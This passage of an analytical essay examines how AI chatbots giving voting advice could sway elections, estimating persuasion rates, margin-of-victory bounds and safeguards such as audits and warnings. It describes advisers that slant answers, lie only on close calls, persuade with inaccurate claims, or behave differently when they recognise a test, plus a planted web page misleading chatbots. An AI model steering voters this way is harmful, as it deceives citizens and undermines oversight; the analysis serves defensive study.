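Lin and colleagues chose each chatbot's candidate at random, regardless of who suited the participant. Some of the changed votes may have matched participants' true rankings better, but the experiments can't show how many.

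Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment that came closer to measuring this. Researchers gave some of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas an AI voter guide, a chatbot based on nonpartisan information, while the others used whatever source they preferred. Those with the chatbot chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely, and were more likely to say they would vote. As with voting advice applications, though, the closeness of a match depends on which issues are included and how the match is calculated.

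Persuasion doesn't require accurate information. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. Even a true claim can mislead by omission, as the three-issue example showed.

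A voter's sense that she has learned something is therefore weak evidence that her vote has improved. Other experiments test whether a warning helps voters resist a slanted answer.

### A reasonable range for uptake

The table below lists the estimates that come closest to measuring changed votes. The figures for candidates and parties are the most useful, but they mix stated voting intentions with reported votes.

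| Setting | Outcome | Change toward the favored side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden remarks over eight weeks, US | hypothetical vote on basic income | 1 |
| Persuasive conversation, US presidential election | stated vote | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Persuasive conversation, Canadian election | stated vote | 5.0 to 7.2 |
| Persuasive conversation, Polish election | stated vote, half the gap | 3 to 7 |
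| Questionnaire tool, all British voters | reported vote | 1.6 |
| Questionnaire tool, undecided British voters | reported vote | 6.7 |
| Persuasive conversation about a policy | support for or opposition to the policy | 14 to 21 |

For a prominent race, a defensible range for uptake is about 1% to 7%. Uptake is probably near the bottom of that range for a voter who has a favorite candidate or asks weeks before the election, and near the top for an undecided voter who asks just before voting. That undecided voter resembles the undecided British voters, and she may trust a chatbot more than most people do because she chose to consult one. In the Canadian experiment, people who trusted AI more changed their preferences more. But a single short answer could affect her less than a long conversation would.

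Uptake could be well above 7% in races for minor offices and on obscure ballot measures, where voters have weaker opinions and fewer other sources. The policy experiments suggest that 15% or 20% is possible, but they measured opinions shortly after a conversation, so they are weak evidence about votes. Whether any of these rates could change a result depends on the winner's margin and how many voters ask the adviser.

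The range is based on net changes in support. If three voters in 100 switch to *c* because of the advice and one switches away, *c* gains two votes although four ballots change. Uptake as defined here is 4%, but the net figure matters more for the result of a two-candidate race.

The experiments on candidates also recorded single votes, not rankings. Germann and colleagues came closest by asking people how likely they were to ever vote for each of five to seven parties. The tool's users rated parties near the top of their results higher and those near the bottom lower. But these users saw a complete list of parties and never asked about two parties at a time.

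No published experiment seems to have let voters ask an AI system to compare pairs of candidates and then recorded the voters' full rankings. We therefore do not yet know how often a real voter who accepts one answer also reverses their ranking of pairs they never asked about.

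## Bounds from the election's margin

The margin of victory determines whether an uptake of 5% could change who wins. The margin is the smallest number of ballots that, if changed, would make someone else win. Election auditors use it to judge whether miscounted or lost ballots could have changed the result, and the same arithmetic applies when an adviser changes how people vote.

Suppose candidate *w* would win if nobody consulted the adviser. An influence budget limits the adviser to changing at most *k* ballots and reversing the order of at most *b* pairs of candidates on each. Candidate *w* is safe if it wins outright whatever the adviser does within that budget. This is similar to being a necessary winner, except that the budget limits how much can change instead of holding particular preferences fixed. The safety conditions below follow from short derivations.

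### How much influence a lead can absorb

Under plurality, the most damaging change is a switch from *w* to the runner-up, which takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Each changed ballot therefore cuts *w*'s lead by at most two, and *w* is safe if

*w*'s lead > 2*k*

With a lead of 10,000 votes, for example, 5,000 voters switching from the leader to the runner-up produce a tie, and 5,001 elect the runner-up. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the margin of victory is never more than half the lead, rounded down, plus one.

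The limit on reversed pairs can give *w* extra protection. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compares two elections in which X beats Y by 50 votes to 49. In the first, X's supporters all rank Y second, so reversing one pair on one ballot elects Y. In the second, they all rank Y last, so reversing one pair on one ballot can at most move X below a third candidate, which leaves X and Y tied at 49. In general, a changed ballot cuts *w*'s lead by two only if the voter ranked *w* first and the runner-up no more than *b* places lower. Any other changed ballot cuts it by at most one.

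Under Borda, each reversed pair moves one point from one candidate to another. Consider *w*'s lead over a rival *c* on one ballot. Reversing a pair that includes neither of them doesn't affect the lead, and reversing a pair that includes only one of them changes it by one point. Reversing *w* and *c* themselves changes it by two points, but each ballot has only one such pair. So *b* reversed pairs cut the lead by at most *b* + 1 points. The lead also can't fall by more than 2(*m* − 1), the drop when *w* goes from first to last and *c* from last to first. *w* is therefore safe if

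*w*'s lead over every rival > *k* × the smaller of *b* + 1 and 2(*m* − 1)

With four candidates and a lead of 30,000 points, *w* can withstand 14,999 changed ballots if each has one reversed pair, but only 4,999 if each has five or six. Reversed pairs count even if the voter never asked about them, so one answer can use up much of the budget. In the earlier ten-candidate example, the answer that reversed at least nine pairs can cut the lead of the voter's first choice over her last choice by ten points.

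Changing one ballot can cut a candidate's margin in any head-to-head contest by at most two votes. If *w* is the Condorcet winner and *w*'s smallest pairwise margin exceeds 2*k*, then *w* remains the Condorcet winner after *k* ballots change, and still wins under Copeland's rule. This condition can be stricter than necessary because a changed ballot reduces *w*'s margin over a rival only if it reverses the order of those two candidates. Suppose an adviser persuades 4,000 voters that one rival is better than *w*, and another 4,000 that a second rival is. If these voters change nothing else in their rankings, *w*'s margin over each rival falls by 8,000, rather than the 16,000 that the condition allows for when 8,000 ballots change.

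All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the eleven-voter profile, for example, B's one-point Borda lead is too small to meet the condition for even one reversed pair, but a single swap can produce at most a tie.

### Why instant runoff has no simple formula

Under instant runoff, the lead in the last round can be a poor guide to the margin of victory. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, give an example with 86 voters:

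- 40 rank A C B D
- 21 rank B C A D
- 20 rank C first and A second
- five rank D B C A

D drops out first, and D's five ballots pass to B, who now has 26 to C's 20. C drops out next, and A beats B by 60 to 26. Reversing that last result would take 17 changed ballots. But if three of D's supporters change only the order of B and C on their ballots, putting C above B, those two candidates tie with 23 votes each. If B then loses the tie-break, all of B's ballots pass to C, and A loses the election to C by 46 to 40. A fourth such voter would make the tie-break unnecessary.

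The margin depends on the orders in which the candidates could drop out. The number of possible orders grows from 24 with four candidates to more than six billion with 13. Blom and colleagues avoid checking them all by building each order backward from the last survivor and calculating a lower bound on the number of ballots that must change to produce it. For B to win in the example, A must drop out before B. A has 40 first places and only 26 ballots rank B above A, so at least seven ballots must change.

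The method always extends the most promising partial order. When an order is complete, the method calculates exactly how many ballots must change to produce it, then discards every partial order that can't beat the best result so far. In the example, the order D, B, A, C requires three changed ballots if ties are broken in the adviser's favor. All remaining possibilities require at least seven, so the margin is three.

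In the worst case, this search could take far too long. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that even a rough approximation of the margin is NP-hard to calculate. Real elections have been much easier. Blom and colleagues calculated exact margins for 29 American races, taking about five seconds at most for each. In 26 of the races, the true margin equaled the number of changed ballots needed to reverse the last round. In the other three it was smaller:

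| Race | Ballots cast | Changes needed in the last round | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 |
| Oakland council, district 3, 2012 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 |
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 |

More recent results also suggest that such surprises are uncommon. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) analyzed 106 single-winner ranked-choice contests in New York City and Alaska. In 104 of them, among the candidates within reach of winning, those who lasted longer were closer to victory. Most races weren't close. The paper's figures imply that the average margin was about 20% of ballots in New York and 16% in Alaska. This margin counts ballots added for a losing candidate, so changing existing ballots could alter the result with fewer.

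### From a lead to an uptake

Suppose a million people vote by plurality, *w* leads by 10,000 votes, and 200,000 voters consult an adviser that favors the runner-up. A net 5,000 switches from *w* to the runner-up would produce a tie, which is an uptake of 2.5% among those who consult the adviser. More generally, the uptake that produces a tie is the lead divided by twice the number of voters who consult the adviser.

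| *w*'s lead, as a share of all votes | 3% of voters consult the adviser | 10% consult it | 20% consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 25% | 12.5% |

The experiments suggested an uptake of about 1% to 7% in prominent races. At those rates, an adviser could overturn a one-point lead if a tenth of voters consulted it, but not if only 3% did. It could overturn a lead of 0.1% in either case. Boehmer and colleagues cite a Wikipedia list of 313 political elections decided by less than 0.1%.

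The table assumes that every changed vote moves directly from *w* to the runner-up. Only *w*'s supporters can make that switch, so if they are half of the 200,000, one in twenty of them must switch. A voter who backs the runner-up instead of staying home or choosing a third candidate changes the lead by one vote, not two. The pro-Harris chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiment changed the gap between Harris and Trump by about 2.9 points. The same effect on 200,000 voters would cut *w*'s lead by 5,800 votes, which isn't enough to erase it. The Canadian gains, of at least 5 points, would produce a tie or better even if none of the new votes came from *w*.

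The race for Pierce County assessor shows why the true margin matters. Suppose one in thirty voters, about 10,400 people, had asked a slanted chatbot for help choosing. Changing 1,111 of their ballots, the true margin, would have required an uptake of about 11%, within the range suggested earlier for minor offices. Using the last-round margin instead would have given a required uptake of 35%. However, the true margin counts only the most useful changes, so the adviser would also have needed the right voters to ask the right questions.

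### Scattered errors and a shared slant

Now suppose that the adviser in the million-voter example has no favorite but makes random errors. Each of the 200,000 voters who consult it has a 2.5% chance of switching between *w* and the runner-up, the only two candidates. About 5,000 votes switch, but in both directions. If these voters split the same way as the whole electorate, *w* starts with 101,000 of their votes and the runner-up with 99,000. On average, *w* loses about 2,525 votes and gains 2,475, so the lead falls by 100. Chance typically moves the lead by another 140 votes or so in either direction. *w* still wins by about 9,900 votes, whereas a consistent slant that moved the same 5,000 votes from *w* to the runner-up would produce a tie.

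Random errors matter more when there are few ballots. Boehmer and colleagues treated Formula 1 seasons as elections in which each race ranks the drivers. In some seasons, an average of five random swaps of neighboring drivers gave the original winner a 22% chance of losing. In their simulated elections, Copeland winners were the most robust to random swaps, followed by Borda, instant-runoff and plurality winners. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) also found Borda winners more robust than plurality winners. These comparisons don't show which rule best resists a consistent slant, because random swaps help *w* on some ballots and hurt *w* on others.

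Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, model AI advice as a shared influence that makes voters' choices depend on one another. One option is correct, and each voter independently picks the one she thinks is correct. Everyone then sees the same AI recommendation. Each voter copies it with probability π and otherwise keeps her own choice, and the group decides by plurality vote.

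Let Δ be how much more likely the average person is to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If the AI recommends a wrong option, the correct option's expected lead over it, as a share of the votes, is

(1 − π)Δ − π

This is positive only if π is less than Δ/(1 + Δ). That limit is about 23% when Δ is 0.3, and just under 1% when Δ is 0.01, as with *w*'s one-point lead. With two candidates, about half of the people who copy the AI would have voted for its choice anyway, so just under 0.5% of ballots change, which matches the plurality condition.

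If π is below the limit, a large group almost always chooses correctly, whatever the AI recommends. With two options and π above the limit, the AI's choice almost always wins, so the group is only as reliable as the AI. Adding voters helps cancel out their own errors, but it doesn't correct an error they copied from the AI.

For smaller groups, the paper calculates a guaranteed minimum chance of success. With 50 people, three options and Δ = 0.3, the minimum is 79% without advice. It rises to 83% if the AI is right 80% of the time and each person has a 5% chance of copying it. A companion paper, *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, gives a minimum of 16% when the AI is right only 20% of the time and the chance of copying is 10%. That figure exaggerates the harm because its older formula can count the AI as supporting every wrong option at once. If the AI's errors are split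 evenly between the two wrong options, the newer formula gives 47%. Both are lower bounds, so the true chance could be much higher.

An error in one adviser affects fewer voters if they use different advisers. Suppose the 200,000 voters are divided equally among four advisers, each equally likely to favor *w* or the runner-up. At an uptake of 2.5%, the runner-up can tie only if all four advisers favor that candidate. If their slants are independent, the chance of this is one in 16, compared with one in two if all the voters use the same adviser. But different models can share a slant, as the Japanese audit's results for the Communist Party suggest.

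### How bad the wrong winner can be

The harm from a changed result depends on how much worse the new winner is for voters. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points, and the distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad that candidate is for the voter. Voters therefore prefer the closer candidate. The welfare ratio is the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the best candidate's total distance.

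Suppose the adviser gets *c* elected over *d*, and a share *s* of the *n* voters truly prefer *c*. Let *L* be the distance between the two candidates.

1. A voter who prefers *c* is at least as close to *c* as to *d*, and her two distances add up to at least *L*. Her distance to *d* is therefore at least *L*/2, so *d*'s total cost is at least *snL*/2.
2. For a voter who prefers *d*, the distance to *c* is at most *L* more than the distance to *d*. So *c*'s total cost exceeds *d*'s by at most (1 − *s*)*nL*.
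3. By the first step, *nL* is at most 2/*s* times *d*'s total cost. Substituting this into the second step gives

*c*'s total cost ≤ (2/*s* − 1) × *d*'s total cost

This follows in a few steps from standard inequalities like those used in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015). If half the voters truly prefer *c*, the worst possible ratio is 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) explains that no voting rule can guarantee a lower ratio without using chance to pick the winner. If the adviser misleads 10% of voters into supporting *c*, *c* can win with only 40% true support, and the worst possible ratio rises to 4.

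The worst case occurs when *c*'s supporters hardly care who wins and *d*'s supporters care a lot. Suppose the candidates are two miles apart, 40 of 100 voters are halfway between them, and the other 60 are at *d*'s position. The 40 are indifferent, but suppose they vote for *c*. The voters' total distance is 160 miles from *c* and 40 miles from *d*. Without the adviser, *d* wins by 60 to 40. If the adviser misleads ten of *d*'s supporters into voting for *c*, the candidates tie, and *c* can win the tie-break even though its total distance is four times *d*'s.

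The worst-case ratio rises smoothly as the adviser misleads more voters, but the actual harm can jump when the winner changes. In the million-voter example, misleading 0.5% of voters raises the worst-case ratio only from 3 to about 3.04. But if the better candidate would otherwise have won, misleading those few voters could still triple the total cost.

With more than two candidates, the bound depends on the voting rule. If *c* is the Condorcet winner on the final ballots, at least half the voters rank *c* above each rival, so the worst case is still 4 when the adviser has misled 10% of the electorate. Under plurality with four candidates, *c* can win with just over 25% of the vote. If 10% of the electorate voted for *c* only because the adviser misled them, about 15% truly rank *c* first, and the same formula gives a worst case of about 12, compared with 7 without the adviser.

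All these bounds depend on costs behaving like distances. Without that assumption, as Cai and colleagues note, the winner can be worse than the best candidate by any factor, because rankings don't record how strongly voters feel.

Lu, Tang and colleagues found much smaller losses in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012), measuring welfare with Borda scores. They studied ten voters who coordinate to elect a chosen candidate but have only estimates of how everyone else will vote. With ballots from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin West, the group often succeeded if its candidate was already one of the top two. Even with only 100 other voters, the winner's Borda score fell by an average of at most just over 3%. In simulated elections with six candidates and 100 other voters, the group changed the result up to 68% of the time, with an average loss of about 4%.

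They explain that the candidates who are easiest to elect are already close to winning, so voters like them nearly as much as the original winner. The same reasoning applies to an adviser that misleads voters, even though the manipulators they study know what they want. If an adviser gets *c* elected instead of *w* under Borda, *w*'s true lead over *c* was at most *k* times the smaller of *b* + 1 and 2(*m* − 1). Suppose there are a million voters and four candidates, and the adviser reverses one pair on each of 10,000 ballots. The new winner's true score is then at most 20,000 points below *w*'s. Since *w* has at least the average score of 1.5 million, the loss is at most about 1.3% of *w*'s score.

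This doesn't contradict the larger worst cases in the spatial model. Borda scores count places on a ballot, so a voter who barely prefers *d* counts as much as one who strongly prefers *d*. The small percentages are reassuring only if places are a good measure of how much voters stand to lose.

### What these bounds require

The safety conditions use the lead *w* would have had without the adviser, which nobody can observe. But officials can apply the same conditions to the counted ballots, because if the adviser changed at most *k* ballots, the counted and original ballots differ on at most *k*. If a candidate then wins a plurality count by more than 2*k* votes, that candidate would also have won without the adviser. The same reasoning applies to the other voting rules.

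Before the election, someone has to estimate the lead. In a close two-candidate race, a random poll of 1,000 voters measures the lead to within about six points either way, and getting within two points takes about 9,600. For ranked ballots, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that a sample can give a good estimate of the margin even under Copeland's rule, where calculating it exactly is NP-hard. Calculating an exact instant-runoff margin requires the full rankings, because round totals don't show where every ballot would go if the candidates dropped out in a different order.

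The bound must also allow for changes in turnout. *w* loses one vote when a supporter stays home because a chatbot gave her the wrong date. Under plurality, *w*'s lead must therefore exceed 2*k* plus the number of voters whom the adviser brings to the polls or keeps away. Blom and colleagues adapt their own method to count added or removed ballots under instant runoff. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate each candidate's chance of winning under some rules when it is unclear who will vote, but it assumes that everyone's preferences are known.

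The limit *b* is hard to check because it requires an estimate of each voter's true ranking. Without one, the Borda condition has to use the maximum of 2(*m* − 1) points per changed ballot, which is 6 points with four candidates and 18 with ten.

The number of changed ballots, *k*, is the hardest to establish. If each voter's ballot depends only on her own conversations, *k* can't exceed the number of people who consult the adviser. This limit is firm but weak, since with 200,000 users, *w* would need a lead of more than 400,000 votes. Assuming an uptake of at most 7% lowers *k* to 14,000 and the required lead to just over 28,000, or 2.8% of a million votes. But 7% is the top of an estimated range, and a more persuasive adviser could exceed it. The number of users is also uncertain, because surveys give only rough figures and the conversation records belong to the companies that run the chatbots.

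## Limits on the adviser and checks by the voter

Nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can count the votes it has changed. But rules for how the chatbot answers can limit that number, and voters can check some of the answers themselves.

### Treating the candidates alike

An adviser is symmetric if its answer depends on the candidates' records and not on their names or the order in which they are listed. Suppose it reads the records of X and Y and tells a voter that X suits her better. If a tester swaps the two records, the adviser should name Y. If the tester changes only the order of the names in the question, the adviser should still name X.

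Sensitivity to the order of the options is the easier part to fix. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that pick from a list of options without writing an explanation. On hard exam questions, the share that each model got right in every order tested was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. A design that processes each option separately made the order irrelevant. Average accuracy did not fall when the researchers trained the model with this design, and it fell by 1.1 points when they added the design afterward.

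Asking the question in every possible order and averaging the answers also cancels out the effect of order, but five options already have 120 orders. Two candidates can be listed in only two orders, so a chatbot could compare each pair both ways and name a candidate only if that candidate wins both times. This would roughly double the computation.

The effect of a candidate's name is harder to test. A tester can swap the records of two invented candidates, but this doesn't work for a well-known politician such as Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, because the model already has too much information about him for a right-wing record to pass as his.

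Symmetry also matters when an adviser recommends nobody. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports on a Brazilian study published just before the October 2026 election. The chatbots avoided recommending a candidate, but 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, named Lula first. Caparroz writes that this isn't a sign of political preference, and Lula was the incumbent and led in many polls. Being named first could still help him if voters judge later candidates against the first one they read about. Chatbots could easily list the names in random order instead.

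An adviser can pass every symmetry test and still steer by leaving things out. In the earlier three-issue example, the adviser that told everyone only about housing was symmetric, because it would have helped *d* just as much if *d* had had *c*'s record.

### Ignoring polls and other candidates

Independence means that an answer about candidates X and Y depends only on X, Y and the voter. A new poll or a third candidate shouldn't change it. Arrow showed that a similar condition is a problem for voting methods that combine many people's rankings, but a single adviser can easily meet it by scoring each candidate separately against the voter's priorities and naming the one with the higher score. The scores put the candidates in a single order, so the adviser's answers will never form a cycle.

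Real chatbots often cite polls without being asked. In May 2026, researchers at the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS) in Rio de Janeiro asked seven chatbots who the best candidate was in several races. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) reports that Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name for governor of São Paulo, citing polls and a prediction market that gave him an 82.5% chance. The researchers had asked who was best, not who would probably win.

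Even the front-runner in the presidential race depended on the source. Bolsonaro was ahead 43.65% to 37.5% on the betting site Polymarket, while Lula was five points ahead in an April poll. Candidates with little support in the polls rarely appeared in the answers.

An adviser that recommends whoever is ahead adds to that candidate's lead. It also lets a mistaken poll, or anyone willing to spend enough to move the betting odds, influence votes.

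Strict independence would have frustrated the Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep Pratt out, because she needed to know who could beat him. An adviser can still help such a voter if it treats "Who suits me better?" and "Who is more likely to beat Pratt?" as separate questions and uses polls only for the second. But a voter who asks "Who should I vote for?" may mean both, so the adviser would have to ask what she means or answer each question in turn.

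### Giving the same answer to the same question

Under a uniformity rule, two voters who ask the same question and state the same priorities get the same answer. Among like-minded voters, this would remove the extra power that private answers gave the adviser in the earlier model. To comply, a chatbot would have to ignore a voter's past conversations or show her a summary of what it is using from them, so that someone else could enter the same summary and compare the answers. It would also have to stop its verdicts from varying at random, as language models' answers often do.

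Under the uniformity rule, voters with different priorities can still get different answers. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) describes a test in which the campaign group Ekō posed as three Brazilian voters with different politics and asked four chatbots the same 25 questions. Grok recommended Bolsonaro to the conservative voter and Lula to the progressive one. The rule permits this, and the advice may have been good. But the rule would also permit the strategy of Titova's challenger, who won by telling left-wing and right-wing voters different true things about his position.

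Uniformity can also turn scattered errors into shared ones. In the earlier example, three parties suited 300 Japanese voters equally well. A uniform adviser that had to name one party would name the same one to all 300. The only fair uniform answer is that the three parties are tied.

### Leaving close calls to the voter

An adviser that abstains describes how the candidates differ and names one only if the choice is clear. Suppose a voter's true preference between candidates *c* and *d* is a number from −100 (strongly *d*) to 100 (strongly *c*), and the adviser's estimate of it is never off by more than 5 points. If the adviser names a candidate only when its estimate is more than 5 points from zero, it never names the wrong one, because an estimate above 5 means the true number is above 0.

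How much this protects an election depends on what voters do when they get no verdict. Suppose true preferences are spread evenly over the whole range, and every estimate is 5 points too favorable to *c*. An adviser that always names someone would wrongly name *c* to voters between −5 and 0, who are 2.5% of the electorate. With the 5-point rule, it names *c* to everyone above 0 and *d* to everyone below −10. The other 5% of voters get no verdict, and all of them prefer *d*. If they toss a coin, half vote for *c*, which is again 2.5% of the electorate. Widening the margin to 10 points makes more supporters of both candidates guess, but *c*'s net gain stays the same.

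Abstention therefore helps only if voters can use the description to choose better than chance. If 80% of the voters left to decide for themselves realize that they prefer *d*, only 1% of the electorate votes for *c* by mistake.

These voters matter because undecided people often settle close elections, and they were also the ones whom advice moved in the British experiment.

Chatbots seldom describe candidates without ranking them. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports on ITS Rio's July tests, in which Claude, when asked for the best candidate, always declined to give an opinion but then gave an overview that put the candidates in order. Across all seven chatbots, ITS Rio found that 90% of answers ranked the candidates, from 76% for Perplexity to 100% for Claude and Grok.

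That 90% may include answers that didn't recommend anyone, because ITS Rio's definition also covers ordered lists, answers that single out one candidate, and answers that mention only a few candidates without explaining why. An overview can still steer a voter in all these ways, especially if she trusts it more because the chatbot has just said it won't take sides.

The threshold for abstaining also has to be the same for every candidate. Otherwise the adviser gives one side's voters more help, as GPT-5 Mini did in Japan by refusing unevenly.

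### Asking more questions than necessary

A voter can protect herself against some false answers by asking redundant questions. In the earlier example, she placed an eighth candidate, N, by binary insertion, and one false answer about N and c4 moved N up four places. If she instead asks about all 28 pairs and ranks the candidates by how many comparisons they win, the same false answer moves one win from c4 to N.

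| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 | c7 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if every answer is true | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins with one false answer | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Now c4 ties with c5, and N ties with c7. Even if she breaks both ties the wrong way, her ballot has two reversed pairs instead of four, and no candidate is more than one place off.

More generally, if *e* answers are false, any two candidates more than *e* + 1 places apart in her true ranking stay in the right order. A false answer to the question comparing those two candidates brings their totals closer by two wins, and any other false answer brings them closer by at most one.

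Few people will ask 28 questions about one office. A voter can instead sort the candidates with at most 17 questions, then ask about each pair two places apart on the finished list, which takes at most six more. If only one answer is false, the answers will contradict each other unless the false one compared two candidates who are neighbors in the voter's true ranking. In that case, only the order of those two is wrong.

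The proof starts with neighbors on the voter's list. She must have asked about each such pair directly, because there is no candidate between them through whom she could infer their order by transitivity. So if the list is wrong, the false answer was about two neighbors on it. Call them x and y, with x wrongly above y. Any candidate who truly belongs between them is now either above x or below y. If one is above x, the candidate just above x is also wrongly above y. If one is below y, the candidate just below y is wrongly below x. In both cases, asking about a pair two places apart reveals the mistake. In the example, that pair is N and c5.

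If the adviser's answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the voter has to ask further questions or check other sources to find out which. Neither method catches an adviser that always favors N, because such an adviser never contradicts itself.

### An adviser that lies only about close calls

A careful adviser might lie only when the voter is unlikely to notice. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of this problem. Each item has a value, and a comparison between two items must be correct if their values differ by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise an adversary chooses the answer and can take all the earlier questions into account.

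Suppose the threshold is 5 points and ten candidates are spaced 5 points apart. A voter could compare two candidates, keep the winner, compare it with the next candidate, and so on, which takes nine questions. If she goes from best to worst, the adviser can name the new candidate as the winner every time, leaving her with the worst one, 45 points below the best.

If she asks about all 45 pairs and chooses the candidate with the most wins, her choice is at most two thresholds, or 10 points, below the best. Suppose candidate X is further below the best than that. X can beat only candidates who are at most one threshold above X, and the best candidate is more than one threshold above all of them. The best candidate therefore beats everyone X beats, and also beats X, so X cannot have the most wins.

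No method can guarantee a better result. With three candidates worth 0, 5 and 10 points, the adviser can falsely rank the first above the second and the second above the third, and truthfully rank the third above the first. These answers form a cycle, so the voter cannot use them to tell which candidate is worth 0, 5 or 10 points.

Choosing some of the comparisons at random reduces the number of questions. Acharya and colleagues' best method finds a candidate within two thresholds of the best, with a probability the voter can set as high as they want. For any fixed probability, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives a method for ranking all *n* candidates with roughly *n* log² *n* comparisons. With high probability, any two candidates it puts in the wrong order are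 within four thresholds of each other. The saving matters more for very long lists than for a ballot with eight names.

Trevisan also describes older results showing that if at most *e* answers are false, a perfect ranking takes a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n* + *en*. This works only if the voter can repeat a question and eventually get a true answer. A chatbot that gives the same false answer every time soon exceeds any limit on the number of false answers.

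### Asking several advisers

A voter can also put the same question to several chatbots and follow the majority. If she asks 2*t* + 1 advisers, she is safe even if *t* of them are corrupt, because the other *t* + 1 are a majority. Three advisers, for example, protect her from one corrupt adviser. Each added adviser means more questions, and asking three advisers about all 28 pairs takes 84.

This guarantee assumes that the honest advisers are always right. Suppose each honest adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and one adviser out of three always gives the false answer. The majority is right only if both honest advisers are, so it is wrong 19% of the time. That is better than picking one of the three at random, which gives a false answer 40% of the time, but worse than relying on a single honest adviser. With five advisers, one of them corrupt, the majority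 is wrong about 5% of the time.

Consulting more advisers doesn't help if they share a source. One planted web page about a candidate for county assessor could mislead every chatbot that reads it, and their agreement would make the voter more confident in the false answer. An official voter guide or a candidate's voting record is therefore a better check on a chatbot than a second chatbot that reads the same pages.

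### Audits and published answers

A single voter can't easily tell whether a chatbot treats other people or other candidates differently, but an auditor can find out by using paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail.

| Rule | What the auditor changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | the candidates' records, or the order of their names | the answer follows the record, and order has no effect |
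| Independence | a poll result or a third candidate | the answer stays the same |
| Uniformity | the account and its history, with the same stated priorities | the answer stays the same |
| Abstention | how closely the two candidates match the voter | the adviser stops naming anyone when the choice is close |

These tests can help bound the adviser's influence. If an auditor tests 300 random pairs of prompts and finds no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce at least one violation about 95% of the time. In the earlier million-voter example, 200,000 people consult the adviser. If each asks one question and the rate is below 1%, violations affect at most about 2,000 of them, so this kind of slant could not overturn a plurality lead of more than 4,000 votes.

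Few current models would pass so cleanly, because the order of names alone often changes their answers. The limit also covers only slants that the tests can detect, and it holds only if the test questions resemble what voters ask. A model that recognizes a test may answer differently in ordinary use.

Audits go out of date when companies update their models, so frequent records are useful. The website of ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* describes a public archive of chatbots' answers about Brazil's presidential race and all 27 races for governor. The institute collects the answers daily and gives researchers, journalists and public bodies access on request.

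The archive contains answers to the institute's own questions. Publishing real voters' conversations would expose their political views. But if answers are uniform, meaning that each depends only on the question and the stated priorities, the company can let anyone look up the answer to any combination of the two without revealing who asked.

Audits can also reach voters through the news. According to Erikson, the Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties in the 2025 parliamentary election. The authority warned people not to use the chatbots for voting advice, and the media reported its findings. Before the municipal elections the following March, it found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones.

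### Warning voters

Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The models argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

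Before talking with a language model, some participants read a short notice that such models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Attitudes moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no warning, and 48% less (plus or minus about 11 percentage points) among those who did. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference beyond the general warning. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, too little to distinguish from no change.

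If a warning had the same effect on votes, it could decide a close election. In the million-voter example, *w* leads by 10,000 votes. An uptake of 4% among the adviser's 200,000 users would move 8,000 votes to the runner-up, and *w* would lose. At half that uptake, 4,000 votes would move, and *w* would still win by 2,000. But the experiments measured views on issues rather than candidates, and did so right after the conversation.

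The experiments also didn't test whether a warning makes people discount a faithful comparison. If the warning reduced the influence of good and bad advice equally, voters would lose about half the benefit of an honest adviser. A company that wanted to steer voters would have little reason to show the warning, so a law would have to require it or an election office would have to provide it.

### What the law requires

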